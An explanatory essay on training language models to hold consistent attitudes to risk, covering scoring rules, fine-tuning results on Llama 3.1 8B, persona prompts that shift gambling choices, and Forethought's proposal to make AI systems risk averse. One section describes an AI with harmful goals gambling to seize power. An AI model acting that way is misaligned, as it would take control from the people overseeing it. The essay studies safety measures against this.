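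A common scoring rule shows why making forecasts more accurate can also make them consistent. Suppose a forecaster loses points equal to the squared error of each answer. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain loses a total of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 points if it rains and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if it stays dry. Changing the forecasts to 55% and 45% reduces these losses to 0.405 and 0.605. The consistent pair scores better whether or not it rains, so the forecaster can improve without learning anything about rain.

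But that improvement is only 0.005. If the true chance of rain is 80%, moving to 80% for rain and 20% for no rain cuts the average error by 0.13, from 0.45 to 0.32. As with the choice between A and B, most of the reward comes from getting the answer right, which also removes the inconsistency.

These studies concern probabilities, but Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B's attitude to risk. They used two targets, one almost risk neutral and the other moderately risk averse. In both, a portfolio's value is its average return minus β times the average of its squared return. This is expected utility with u(x) = x − βx², so a model that matched either target exactly would satisfy independence.

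On portfolios the model had not seen in training, the estimated β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Both estimates are close to their targets, although the targets fall outside the 95% ranges implied by the reported standard errors. Buchanan and Foster also penalised several faults, including a preference for the first option, cyclic preferences, and changes in preference when a plainly worse third portfolio appeared.

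The extra penalties helped with some faults more than others.

| Model | Equal treatment of identical options | Unaffected by a worse third option | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 |
| Nearly risk neutral, target only | 0.606 | 0.355 | 1.000 |
| Nearly risk neutral, with penalties | 0.994 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Moderately risk averse, target only | 0.997 | 0.587 | 0.999 |
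| Moderately risk averse, with penalties | 0.987 | 0.800 | 0.958 |

Training on the target alone made both models much more sensitive to a worse third option than the original was. The penalties removed this increase fully in the nearly risk-neutral model but only partly in the other, where 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios now produced a cycle. A developer who checked only whether the model had learned the intended attitude to risk would have missed these faults.

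### Whether a correction carries to other personas

A developer usually trains and tests the default assistant, but a prompt can replace it with another character. The nearest evidence on the effect comes from Tak and colleagues. They took the reasoning models whose choices had closely followed average payments and told them to act as though they felt fear or anger. A Qwen3 model acting afraid almost never gambled, however good the odds, and one acting angry gambled even when the sure payment was worth more.

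The model could still calculate, but the prompt changed what it did with the result. In a moral version of the task, one option saved one life for certain, and the other had a 25% chance of saving five lives and otherwise saved three. A model playing a frightened person worked out that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average. It then chose the first because the prompt had asked for fear, even though the second would save at least three lives.

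Compliance with the axioms fell only modestly under these prompts, which suggests that consistency may carry over better than an attitude to risk does. The two are separate, since a person who never gambles can still be perfectly consistent. But the independence questions still included an instruction to maximise money, which may again explain the high scores.

These prompts also changed the choices of a model that had not first been trained out of a particular bias. A direct test would start with a model that chooses A and D under several personas, penalise that combination only when the model answers as the default assistant, and then repeat the four gambles under personas that never appeared in the training. A second copy of the model should receive the same amount of unrelated training, because any further training might alter the personas.

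If the personas keep their own attitudes to risk but stop combining A with D, the training has changed something they share. If they all start taking B and D, it has given them the assistant's preferences as well as its consistency. If only the assistant changes, the bias is still in the weights, and a trader can exploit it with a prompt that brings it out. Personas in smaller models appear to share some of the mechanisms that rank options, so the result might also differ between small and large models.

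### Training a consistent aversion to risk

A consistent model need not be risk neutral. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems to be risk averse about resources such as money and computing power as a safety measure. Forethought argues that a risk-neutral system with harmful goals might try to seize power for even a moderate chance of an enormous gain, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse one would accept a small, more reliable payment to cooperate.

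Forethought recommends the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk averse it is. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the system makes the same choice between two gambles however rich it already is. With α at 0.01, it prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100. It would also prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

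With this α, $3,000 and $4,000 are both worth almost exactly 1. A is therefore worth about 1 and B about 0.8, while C is worth about 0.25 and D about 0.20, so the system chooses A and C. If α is below about 0.00014, it chooses B and D. As with any utility function for money, no value of α makes it choose A and D.

The card pump therefore fails against this system, although the system gives up $200 of average payment every time it takes A. Forethought argues that such preferences would also survive reflection, since they fit expected utility theory and the usual money pumps can't exploit them. A long run of similar bets would not change them either, because such a system refuses the same bet at every level of wealth. Real systems could only approximate the formula, and Forethought accepts that they might therefore still have some of these problems.

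Forethought suggests several ways to train risk aversion. A developer could describe it in the document that sets out how the model should behave, train on texts that depict AI systems as risk averse, or reward risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions. More ambitiously, the developer could offer the model real gambles, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and reward the choice with the higher utility under the chosen formula. The developer would then run the gamble and let the model decide how to spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. The developer does not need to know what the model already owns, because under this formula the right choice is the same at every level of wealth.

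Very little training may be enough to change a model's attitude to risk in ordinary choices. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training on 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk averse. Showing that the new attitude extends to much larger stakes is harder, because nobody can safely train a model on a real chance to seize power. Forethought proposes training with prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes up to $100,000. In Forethought's first experiments, by Zhang and colleagues, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high ones.

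*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also reports that models with 9 to 31 billion parameters stayed risk averse in settings unlike those in training. It leaves open whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for a developer to buy their cooperation.

Whether training removes the bias could depend on the choice of examples. Forethought's two simplest examples, $40 against a 50% chance of $100 and $4 against a 50% chance of $10, both include a sure payment. A model trained only on pairs like these could learn to take whatever is certain, without learning anything about choices between two risky options. It would then choose A over B but might still choose D over C, so training meant to produce consistent risk aversion could instead teach the A-and-D pattern. Forethought recommends varying the prizes and probabilities widely. To remove the bias, that variation has to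 include pairs like C and D, with a reward for choosing C.
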